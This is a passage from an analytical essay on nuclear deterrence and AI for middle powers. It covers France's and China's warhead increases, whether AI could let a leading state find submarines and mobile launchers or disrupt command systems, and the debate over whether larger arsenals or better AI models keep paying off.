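In 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, under which allied aircraft would carry American bombs in a war. This will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998. But the bombs will remain under American control, so the aircraft will not add to the nuclear force Britain could use alone.

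### France's first increase since 1992

France reduced its arsenal from more than 540 warheads in 1992 to about 290. President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300 in 2008. In 2015 President François Hollande said France had 300 warheads, 48 submarine-launched missiles and 54 cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase and that France would stop publishing figures. In the speech, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he pointed to four developments:

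- rivals were improving their defences;
- regional powers were emerging;
- adversaries might act together;
- nuclear weapons might spread to more states.

He said that France had to be certain of inflicting damage from which no adversary or combination of adversaries would ever recover, but that it did not need an arsenal equal to anyone else's. He ruled out an arms race.

The reference to combinations could matter as much as the one to defences. If ten warheads must reach each of two countries instead of one, and 80 per cent are reliable and 50 per cent of those penetrate, the number required doubles from 25 to 50, even if neither country adds an interceptor.

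Macron did not say how large the increase would be or which weapons would carry the new warheads. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, Héloïse Fayet (2026) reports that the defence minister expects production by about 2030. France could put more warheads on each of its M51 submarine missiles or build more cruise missiles for its Rafale aircraft. It closed its plants for making weapons-grade uranium and plutonium after the Cold War, so it will have to recycle old material. In *“Forward Deterrence” and the New Age of France’s Nuclear Deterrence*, Timothée Albessard (2026) cites an estimate that France kept about six tonnes of plutonium and 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, and thinks this is enough for dozens more warheads.

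Macron also announced *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence, under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and France may temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. Spreading the aircraft across Europe would make them harder to destroy on the ground. Macron refused to offer a strict guarantee, saying it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), the plan is also meant to prevent proliferation, presumably because allies with a stake in the French deterrent have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

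Eight countries, including Britain, initially joined France's nuclear deterrence initiative. By late October there were ten, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026). That month, British Typhoons took part in an exercise in which Rafales flew a simulated nuclear mission. In November, French and Swedish forces held a joint nuclear-deterrence exercise without actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

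### China's new silos

China has expanded much faster than Britain or France. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and Kristensen and Korda put it at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, which they published with two co-authors in July, gives about 600, with more in production. The difference shows how rough these estimates are. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030, which would mean adding at least 75 a year, nearly four times the estimated increase for 2025.

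China's new missile silos are the most visible change. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found three large silo fields in northern China, where it seemed to be building about 250 silos, more than ten times as many as it then had for intercontinental missiles. The US Defense Department thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though not all of China's launchers hold missiles. China is also developing an early-warning system and may have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

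Many officials and analysts in Washington see China's build-up as a break with minimum deterrence and a rapid move towards parity. In 2021 Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, said that China was on course for "a de facto first-strike capability". Lyle Goldstein's *Raising the Minimum* (2022) calls this a gross exaggeration. The United States could retaliate even if China destroyed every American silo, because China could not destroy American missile submarines at sea. Goldstein thinks China is trying to secure its own second-strike capability and to convince even the most hawkish American officials that they cannot coerce it, above all over Taiwan.

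Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, also sees the buildup as continuing an old strategy. He argues from Chinese sources that the size and shape of the force have followed Chinese leaders' view of who their main adversary is. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union. The United States is harder to deter with a small force because it has better means of finding and intercepting missiles.

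Counting warheads cannot settle the dispute, because even a modest aim can justify a large arsenal if planners are pessimistic enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese planners want only ten warheads to reach the United States. If they expect 10 per cent of their weapons to survive a first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors to work and 20 per cent of those to get through missile defences, they need 10 / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 625 warheads, almost exactly the present estimate. If they expect half to survive, they need only 125.

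A state planning to destroy its adversary's silos would want many accurate warheads on each missile, because one missile could then destroy several silos. China has been able to build such missiles since the early 1980s, but did not deploy them until 2014. Kristensen and Korda think it has fitted fewer multiple warheads than it could have, and probably none in the new silo fields. Silos with one warhead each suit a state that wants to survive an attack, because an attacker that assigned two warheads to each of 250 silos would use up 500. The attacker would also have to target empty silos unless it knew which they were.

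American planners still have reason to worry. If China later put three warheads on each missile in 250 silos, those silos alone would hold 750 warheads. For decades Chinese leaders meant to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, but with fixed silos and early warning they could launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. This would make retaliation more certain, but a false alarm could start a war. The evidence fits a move towards assured retaliation better than a bid for parity, although China is creating room for a larger force.

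### Competing explanations

French officials emphasise missile defences most when explaining their arsenal increase, and the history of Chevaline makes this reason plausible. But Macron also said that the newest French submarine warhead was designed to penetrate all defences, and Fayet notes that he did not question whether French weapons could get through today. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, France's defence ministry says it is anticipating improvements in defences. Planning ahead is reasonable because a new warhead takes years to make and then serves for decades, but it means relying on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

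American missile defences may also raise the number of warheads France needs, even though France is an ally. Astrid Chevreuil writes in *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that French officials expect Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, to set off a wider competition in missile defence. If Russia and China respond by building more interceptors, fewer French warheads will get through.

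Fear of counterforce attacks explains the Chinese increase far better than the European ones. Most of China's missiles are on land, where a first strike could destroy them, so if China builds more missiles and silos, more of them would survive. Adding warheads to a British or French submarine does not make it harder to find, and an enemy that sank the submarine would destroy the extra warheads too.

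Protecting allies clearly matters in the French case, since Macron announced the larger arsenal and forward deterrence in the same speech. French officials have always denied that the size of the arsenal depends on its European role, but Fayet suspects that reassurance played a part. Chevreuil thinks 290 warheads might have been enough to deter adversaries, but that allies used to American ideas of deterrence wanted a larger number. Denis Healey had made a similar point when he said that allies need far more convincing than enemies do. Reassuring allies is a weaker explanation for the British decision of 2021, which came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's return to office. China may want a larger arsenal to undermine American promises to protect others. Goldstein argues that the promises to defend Taiwan and other partners rest partly on a threat to use nuclear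 weapons first, which China wants to make less believable.

The status explanation is harder to test. Macron said that to be free a country must be feared, and to be feared it must be powerful. China displayed new missiles at a military parade in September 2025. But a government mainly seeking prestige would have little reason to hide its warhead totals, as Britain and now France do. Prestige might explain an impressive new missile or submarine better than it explains a few dozen unseen warheads.

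### Has France abandoned strict sufficiency?

Strict sufficiency is the French principle that the arsenal should be no larger than needed to inflict unacceptable damage. In March 2026, Macron said France had always kept its arsenal at levels "strictly consistent" with the operational effectiveness of its deterrent, but he did not use the phrase "strict sufficiency".

Albessard thinks France has departed from the principle. He points out that Macron also replaced "unacceptable damage" with damage from which an adversary could not recover. The new standard sounds much higher and, unlike the old one, does not depend on what the adversary stands to gain. If Macron intended this change, he has raised A, the number of warheads that must arrive, and France needs a bigger force even if defences have not changed.

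Others think he applied the principle to new conditions. Emmanuelle Maitre, of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French research institute, told a parliamentary hearing in April that the change of wording did not alter the substance. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026) records her account of how France sizes its force. The president makes a political judgement about how much damage an adversary could not recover from, and planners make technical judgements about what it takes to do that damage, given the weapons and the defences. On this view, the principle never required a fixed ceiling of 300. Chevreuil agrees, and the House of Commons Library, which briefs British members of parliament, still describes French policy as strict sufficiency after the increase.

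The second reading follows the logic of minimum deterrence more closely, because a state that keeps the same number of warheads threatens less damage if fewer of them would get through. But only part of the increase fits that logic. Extra warheads to overcome better defences are consistent with strict sufficiency, and so are warheads for a second adversary if France might have to deter two at once. Warheads that France adds only to reassure Germany or Poland are not, because by definition they exceed the number needed to inflict unacceptable damage.

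Without published numbers, outsiders can no longer check how much of the increase serves each purpose. The ceiling of 300 may have been arbitrary, but a president who wanted to exceed it had to say so. The choice of weapon will give some indication of the purpose. More warheads on the M51s would point to missile defences as the main reason, while more cruise missiles would point to reassurance, since allies can see the Rafales that carry them land at their own air bases. Kristensen and Korda report that France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafales by 2035, and expect its stockpile to grow as a result.

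## Whether AI could disarm small nuclear forces

A country with a large lead in AI might be able to find and destroy a small nuclear force before launch, or keep the order to fire from reaching it. Britain and France would then lose their main protection against more powerful states. If no AI lead makes this possible, they can trail in AI without fearing conquest.

In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Wu criticised for assuming that American intelligence was perfect, made the general case that small arsenals are becoming vulnerable. They summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them or building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that missiles are now accurate enough to destroy silos, sensors are getting better at finding hidden weapons, and cuts since the Cold War have left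 attackers with fewer targets. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two would survive now.

Britain and France have no missile silos, so greater accuracy threatens only their bases and airfields. Their deterrents depend on concealment, and Lieber and Press are more cautious about whether hidden forces can be found. They accept that finding them "remains a major challenge", but think that hiding is harder than ever. They expect the strongest countries to keep their weapons safe and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

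One reply is that a vulnerable arsenal can still deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, attributes this view to the optimists in the debate, and it is close to Goldstein's argument about first-strike uncertainty. If the optimists are right, better sensors would negate a deterrent only if they made an attacker nearly certain of success.

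### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that the ordinary noise of the sea can hide them. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

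AI could help find submarines by combining faint traces from many sensors, including underwater microphones, magnetic detectors and radar satellites that scan the sea surface for disturbances. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine once it is detected. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a country with a large AI lead could afford to do this on a scale that would expose submarines across the oceans. He accepts that satellites would detect a submarine only briefly, so drones would have to do the continuous tracking.

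AI can't recover a submarine's trace if no sensor picked it up. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and searching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. A defender can also make its submarines quieter, use decoys and interfere with the searcher's sensors. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of Chinese, Russian and American submarines, points out that the technologies that threaten a submarine can also protect it from the vessels hunting it. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for the next 20 years and beyond.

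The easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port, according to the Hoover Institution. Britain and France each have a single base for their missile submarines, so an enemy knows where to wait. But defenders can search the approaches to one port for enemy trackers far more easily than they could search an ocean, and they may not need the world's best AI to do it.

The United States, an ally of Britain and France, is the country best placed to hunt their submarines. Defense One (2020) quoted the analyst Owen Cote's judgement that only the United States had the global presence and the full range of equipment to make very quiet submarines potentially vulnerable. Russia, the main adversary of Britain and France, is not an AI leader, and China's navy operates mostly far from the Atlantic. Large numbers of cheap drones could eventually make warships and overseas bases less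 important, which would increase the danger from China.

### One submarine or hundreds of launchers

If a new technique let an attacker destroy nine out of ten hidden weapons, a state with 300 mobile launchers would probably have about 30 left, and the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation. Against a state with one submarine at sea, the attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation.

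Some of the best-known reassurances about AI therefore apply better to China than to Britain. In her summary of her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Luisa Rodriguez wrote that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the geopolitical stakes. Such a strike would leave China with about 31 of its roughly 620 warheads. Similarly, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks an attack on a rival's arsenal using speculative AI-designed weapons could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Britain's force at sea, by contrast, would probably either survive intact or be destroyed entirely.

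A small force also gives a patient attacker more opportunities. Suppose an enemy knows each submarine's position 2 per cent of the time, at random moments. If Britain has one submarine on patrol, the enemy could destroy the whole force at sea for a total of about seven days a year. If Britain has two, and the enemy finds each one independently, it knows both positions at once for only about three and a half hours a year. An enemy planning a surprise attack in peacetime can wait for such a moment, though it probably couldn't in a crisis.

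Britain could make its force harder to disarm by keeping a second submarine at sea, but a fleet of four can't always do that, and the government plans to build only four replacements. France's force is somewhat harder to disarm because France can also disperse its Rafale aircraft, which carry nuclear missiles. Each country could also benefit from the other's patrols if an attacker believed that both would retaliate for an attack on either. The attacker would then have to find a British and a French submarine at the same time.

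### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Britain and France have no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, but a middle power that wanted a more varied force might consider them.

AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine. China displays its launchers at parades, where anyone can photograph them, and AI trained on these photographs could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The attacker would still have to find every launcher at about the same time, and each one could move before a weapon arrived. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. At twice the speed, the area would be four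 times as large.

Many of the defences are simple. Lalwani described work by Thomas MacDonald, a specialist on mobile missiles, who suggests covering roads with netting and building decoy vehicles. A state can also move launchers at night or under cloud, although cloud does not stop radar. Countries that trail in AI can use these measures without matching the attacker's technology.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer, because the defender can keep adding decoys and other deceptions. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could guarantee a successful first strike against a determined defender. But a problem that can't be solved in general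 can still have easy cases, and a country that rarely moved its launchers might be one.

### Breaking into command systems

Instead of targeting the weapons, an attacker might try to disable the networks that carry warnings and orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, but also the most uncertain, because AI is already affecting cybersecurity and governments keep these networks secret. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take full control of a rival's early-warning system. But he cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay such a system.

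To cut a country's contact with its nuclear weapons, AI would have to find flaws in networks that are largely isolated from the outside world. The attacker would also have to keep its access hidden until the attack. It could not rehearse on the real networks, because the victim might mistake a test for the start of a war. A simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target. The disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored contact.

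Defenders can isolate their networks more strictly and keep several independent means of communication. Fearon suggests combining encryption with random codes printed on paper, which could offer some protection even if AI broke the encryption.

As an unusual safeguard, each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, so an attacker that cut every link to London could not assume that the submarine would hold its fire. But the commander would still have to judge from incomplete information whether Britain had been destroyed, and an attacker might try to make that judgement harder.

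Using AI in nuclear command systems could create new weaknesses. Kristensen and Korda report that, as far as outsiders can tell, nuclear-armed states use AI mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training. A government that wanted to use AI for warning or targeting would have to trust the model, and a government behind in AI might have to buy that model from abroad.

### Making missile defence cheaper

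AI could help missile defences predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys, and could help engineers design lighter interceptors. The United States would still have less than half an hour to stop a long-range missile fired from Russia or China. It would also need good data on decoys, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

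Britain has more reason than Russia to worry about a shield that could stop North Korea's missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads, not all of them for long-range missiles. Before the British government stopped publishing figures in 2021, it said that each submarine on patrol carried no more than 40 warheads. British missiles are more sophisticated than North Korea's, and the country building the shield is an ally, but a Russian or Chinese system of similar quality would be a serious problem for Britain.

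Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so building more missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, missile defence would become the better investment.

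His evidence does not support such a large change. He expects AI to reduce military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile. At the two American launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up about half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale points out that production also involves office work, and that many parts are expensive because of their design and testing, but production costs would still have to fall by about 97 per cent to bring the price down to $100,000. On the other hand, $1 million is far too low for a Trident missile, which costs tens of millions of dollars, although each one can carry several warheads.

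A state facing a very good missile defence could also deliver its warheads by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Britain and France have no such weapon, and developing one would take years.

### Could superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

The most serious threat would come from an AI leader that advanced on all these fronts at once. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. To gain this advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible but do not rule it out.

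The prospect of lasting dominance would make an attacker harder to deter. Suppose retaliation would do the attacker 200 units of harm. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to offset a gain of 10 units, but if lasting dominance were worth 100 units, offsetting it would take a 50 per cent chance. But disarming Britain alone would not bring dominance. The attacker would also have to neutralise the much larger arsenals of its main rivals, and failure against any of them could be catastrophic.

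The argument that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could bring such an advantage relies mainly on speed. If AI takes over AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the leader could then use its models to design weapons. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their retaliatory forces in time. With AI doing military research, one country might move years or decades ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between the only state with superintelligence and the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out nuclear deterrence, since the Aztecs had no weapon that could destroy a Spanish city.

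Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not make an attacker confident enough to strike. A disarming attack depends on thousands of steps, from sensors to missiles, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. If it had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. Backup systems would improve the odds, but AI would still have little data for estimating those odds. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

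Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, but he sees no way to plan for an opponent with unlimited powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less willing to assume limits on what superintelligence could do. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

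Much of the disagreement is about time. Pimpale's scenario requires large fleets of satellites, drones and interceptors, which other countries would see under construction. Fearon assumes these countries would use the warning to protect their weapons. A state with mobile missiles could put up netting and build decoys in weeks or months, whereas Britain would need many years to build another submarine. A slow build-up by the AI leader would probably give Britain and France time to respond, but a sudden breakthrough in detection might not. Fearon's case is the stronger one for large, varied arsenals, but it is less reassuring for a country with one submarine at sea.

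### Fear of a future first strike

Governments have to decide on their nuclear forces long before they know what AI will be able to do. Britain's new Dreadnought-class submarines are due to enter service in the 2030s and remain for about 30 years, well beyond the 20-year period for which Stefanick is most confident. If ministers expect the oceans to become easier to search, they have to pay now for quieter submarines, better protection or a second kind of weapon.

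Fear could also make a crisis more dangerous. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a worry that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before an enemy can disarm them. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire, and that weaker states might be tempted to automate the decision. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might attack first if it believed a rival was close to an AI system that could neutralise its deterrent. AI developers can make large advances within months, so leaders might feel they had little time to check whether the rival was really that close.

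Deterrence could also fail while the British submarine was safe if an AI system wrongly reported that it had found the submarine and the attacker's leaders believed the report.

The country leading in AI could try to calm these fears by promising not to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest think such promises could help while other governments remain unsure what AI can do. But breaking the promise might harm the leading country much less once it became far more powerful, and the leaders who made the promise might no longer be in office. Pimpale sees a similar problem with treaties, because a leading country has little reason to accept limits that would benefit only the countries behind it.

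### Countries without nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most AI middle powers are not among them. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to deter nuclear attack, so their security depends on how AI affects American forces and those of America's adversaries.

An American lead in AI might strengthen the US guarantee to defend its allies. Lieber and Press think the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons could help the United States defend them. A president who could stop most North Korean missiles would risk fewer American lives by defending South Korea. But if North Korea's leaders thought they were about to lose their weapons, they would have more reason to use them early. South Korea and Japan are within easy reach of those weapons. A Chinese lead in AI could weaken the US guarantee by making the United States more vulnerable.

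Even a secure nuclear force protects a country only when the stakes are high enough to make the threat of using it believable. Fearon points out that North Korea's weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. Such weapons would be much less useful against a foreign government that restricted access to AI. When Anthropic suspended its newest models in June 2026, nuclear-armed Britain and France lost access just as Germany and Japan did.

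## Whether being behind is safe: diminishing returns in nuclear weapons and in AI

A state can safely trail its rivals in some kind of power if having more of it eventually stops helping. Minimum deterrence rests on the assumption that, beyond some number, further warheads add little to a state's security. If AI capability has a similar saturation point, a middle power can aim for a fixed level without having to keep up with the leader. Otherwise, every level it reaches will become inadequate as the leader improves.

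### The saturation thesis

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz stated the thesis most boldly. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he argued that the value of a conventional force depends on the force it faces, so a thousand tanks may be plenty against 500 but far too few against 5,000. A retaliatory nuclear force only has to destroy its targets, however many missiles the other side has. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz concluded that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can be confident of disarming another. He also thought that even weak and poor states could easily build forces that would survive an attack, and could deliver the bombs by truck or small boat if necessary. China's long struggle to protect its missiles suggests that he underestimated the difficulty.

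*The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (Forsyth, 2012) gives the example of a state with 100 weapons that loses half in a surprise attack. It can still strike back about 50 times, and few leaders would run that risk. With 1,000 weapons it could strike back 500 times, but the threat of 50 would already have deterred the attacker. This conclusion depends on the share of weapons that survives. If the attack destroys 98 per cent, the smaller force has two weapons left and the larger one has 20, and that difference could matter a great deal.

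The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a related point in the late 1950s in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that Americans mistook the technological race for a problem of matching the Soviet Union's striking forces, and underestimated how hard deterrence would be to achieve. He agreed with Waltz that comparing totals was the wrong test, but thought the ability to strike back was harder to secure than Waltz did. Saturation therefore applies to the warheads a state could deliver after being attacked, while the number it must own to do so can keep rising.

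### Does the larger arsenal win crises?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University argued that extra nuclear weapons are useful because a state with many more of them than its nuclear-armed opponent does better in a confrontation (Kroenig, 2013). He treated a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. How much risk a state will run depends on what it would gain by winning and lose in a war. Suppose both sides value the prize at 10. The state with the smaller arsenal would lose 400 in a nuclear war, while the other would lose 200, because it could destroy some of its opponent's weapons first. The first state should give way when the risk of war passes 10/400, or 2.5 per cent, and the second only when it passes 5 per cent. The state with the larger arsenal would therefore win the crisis, even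 though war would be ruinous for both.

Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between 1946 and 2001. The crises involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. He recorded whether each state had the larger arsenal and whether it won, counting compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure. Using a regression model that controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes of the crisis, he found that states with larger arsenals were more likely to win.

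*Survivability not Superiority*, a draft paper from Harvard by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), repeated the analysis and found much weaker evidence for the result. The two observations in a pair are not independent, because if the United States wins a crisis, the Soviet Union does not. Kroenig had tried to allow for this, but an error in his data sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting it widened the margin of uncertainty around his main finding by about 43 per cent. A further correction for the small sample raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.07. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if arsenal size made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

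A p-value of 0.07 does not show that superiority is useless. A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on a few cases. Even with a milder correction for sample size, the finding lost its statistical significance when Higgins and colleagues left out the Afghan crisis of 1979, and also when they instead left out Britain and France, which they thought should not count as separate contestants because both were American allies. Some of the entries were doubtful too. Kroenig included France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although it had no usable weapon until 1964. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlap so much that Higgins and colleagues preferred to record neither as superior in 1999 and 2001.

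The Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969, which is also in the data, shows how hard it is to name a winner. The larger Soviet arsenal did not prevent the Chinese ambush, but it may have helped bring China to the negotiating table.

Higgins and colleagues found that having an assured second strike was consistently associated with winning, while having more weapons was not. Minimum deterrence would predict this. But they warned against drawing firm conclusions from the finding, which comes from the same few crises.

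Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used a larger and different set of cases, more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat uses the prospect of force to make another state change what it is doing, for example by giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat aims to stop it from acting. Many of the threats came from states without nuclear weapons, and those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things, and that using them as a punishment would badly damage the user's own interests. They accept that the weapons may still be useful for deterrence.

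In an exchange on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed, because they also showed no benefit from conventional strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that theories of bargaining predict this result. A later post on the blog accepted their reply but pointed out that it also undermines their conclusion about nuclear weapons. Suppose a weak state demands one island and gets it 40 per cent of the time, while a strong state demands three and gets them 40 per cent of the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much.

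Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate have neglected this kind of selection. When states can see a crisis coming, those that expect to lose stay out of it. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, and their outcomes depend on how each side signals its resolve. A list of actual crises therefore leaves out disputes in which a large arsenal scared a weaker state into staying quiet, as well as those in which a small arsenal deterred a stronger state from starting a crisis.

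Other researchers doubt that a single answer exists. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings to differences between crises, which make the results depend on the choice of cases and methods. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds that nuclear superiority helps in narrow circumstances, when a state is under pressure and conventionally weak but has far more nuclear weapons than its challenger. It also finds that such a state often threatens escalation only as a last resort.

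The studies offer modest support for saturation. A large advantage in warheads did not bring victory reliably enough for researchers to agree that it helped. But with only 26 pairs of opponents, the studies could have missed even a substantial effect. They also measure who got their way in a dispute, whereas minimum deterrence is meant only to prevent a major attack on the smaller state.

### Fixed standards and contests

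Whether AI capability saturates depends on the task. Some tasks have a fixed standard, and a model that meets it is good enough however much better another model may be. If a model reads 99.5 per cent of invoices correctly, a perfect model can improve on it by only half a percentage point. Other tasks are contests, in which only relative ability counts. In chess, the standard rating formula gives a player's expected share of the points as

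1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 100 points gives an expected share of about 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent. If both players improve by 500 points, they play far better chess and the weaker one loses just as often.

Nuclear weapons let a weaker state meet a fixed standard, such as being able to destroy a certain number of cities, instead of competing with a stronger state's arsenal. A middle power that wants to rely on sufficient AI has to find uses of AI for which meeting a fixed standard is also enough.

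Much routine economic work does not need the best AI models. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern, 2026), a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that models close to the best are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. It argues that whether organisations build the models into their daily work matters more. The commentary gives no measurements and makes the case for a partnership between Britain and Canada, but its claim is plausible for any job with a clear standard of success. The claim is less plausible where firms compete, as when two drug companies try to patent the same molecule or two carmakers seek the same customers. A country could have well-run hospitals and tax offices and still lose its export industries to foreign firms with better models.

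Cyber defence falls between the two. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws, and a better model finds every flaw a weaker one finds, plus some harder ones. If the defender's model finds 80 and the attacker's finds 90, the attacker has ten ways in. If the defender later gets a model that finds 90 while the attacker's finds 95, five remain. The gap shrinks as fewer flaws remain to be found, so defence can saturate for a system that never changes. But most organisations keep installing new software, which brings new flaws. The attacker also needs only one way in, so a small difference between models can matter more here than in office work. A defender can compensate without a better model by, for example, isolating important systems and keeping backups.

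Military planning is more clearly a contest, because each side is trying to outwit the other. McDonald and his co-authors accept, as an exception to their own argument, that some military uses may require models that are milliseconds faster than an adversary's. The forces a country has limit what a better planner can achieve, since no plan can turn ten brigades into 100. The larger difficulty for a middle power is knowing how its AI compares with its rivals'. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI capability as they count aircraft or missiles, and that existing tests of it are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could each believe they were likely to win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

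AI research differs most from nuclear weapons in that a lead can help to create a bigger one, because a good AI model can help to build its successor in a way that a thousandth warhead cannot. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Hatz describes a model of AI competition by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race, in which being first brings a special advantage. Stafford and colleagues found that competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

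Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful that AI can do all of this work. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. But much of AI engineering is easy to check, because engineers can measure whether a program runs faster. AI could therefore widen a leader's advantage well before it can do original research unaided.

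### What an eight-month lag means

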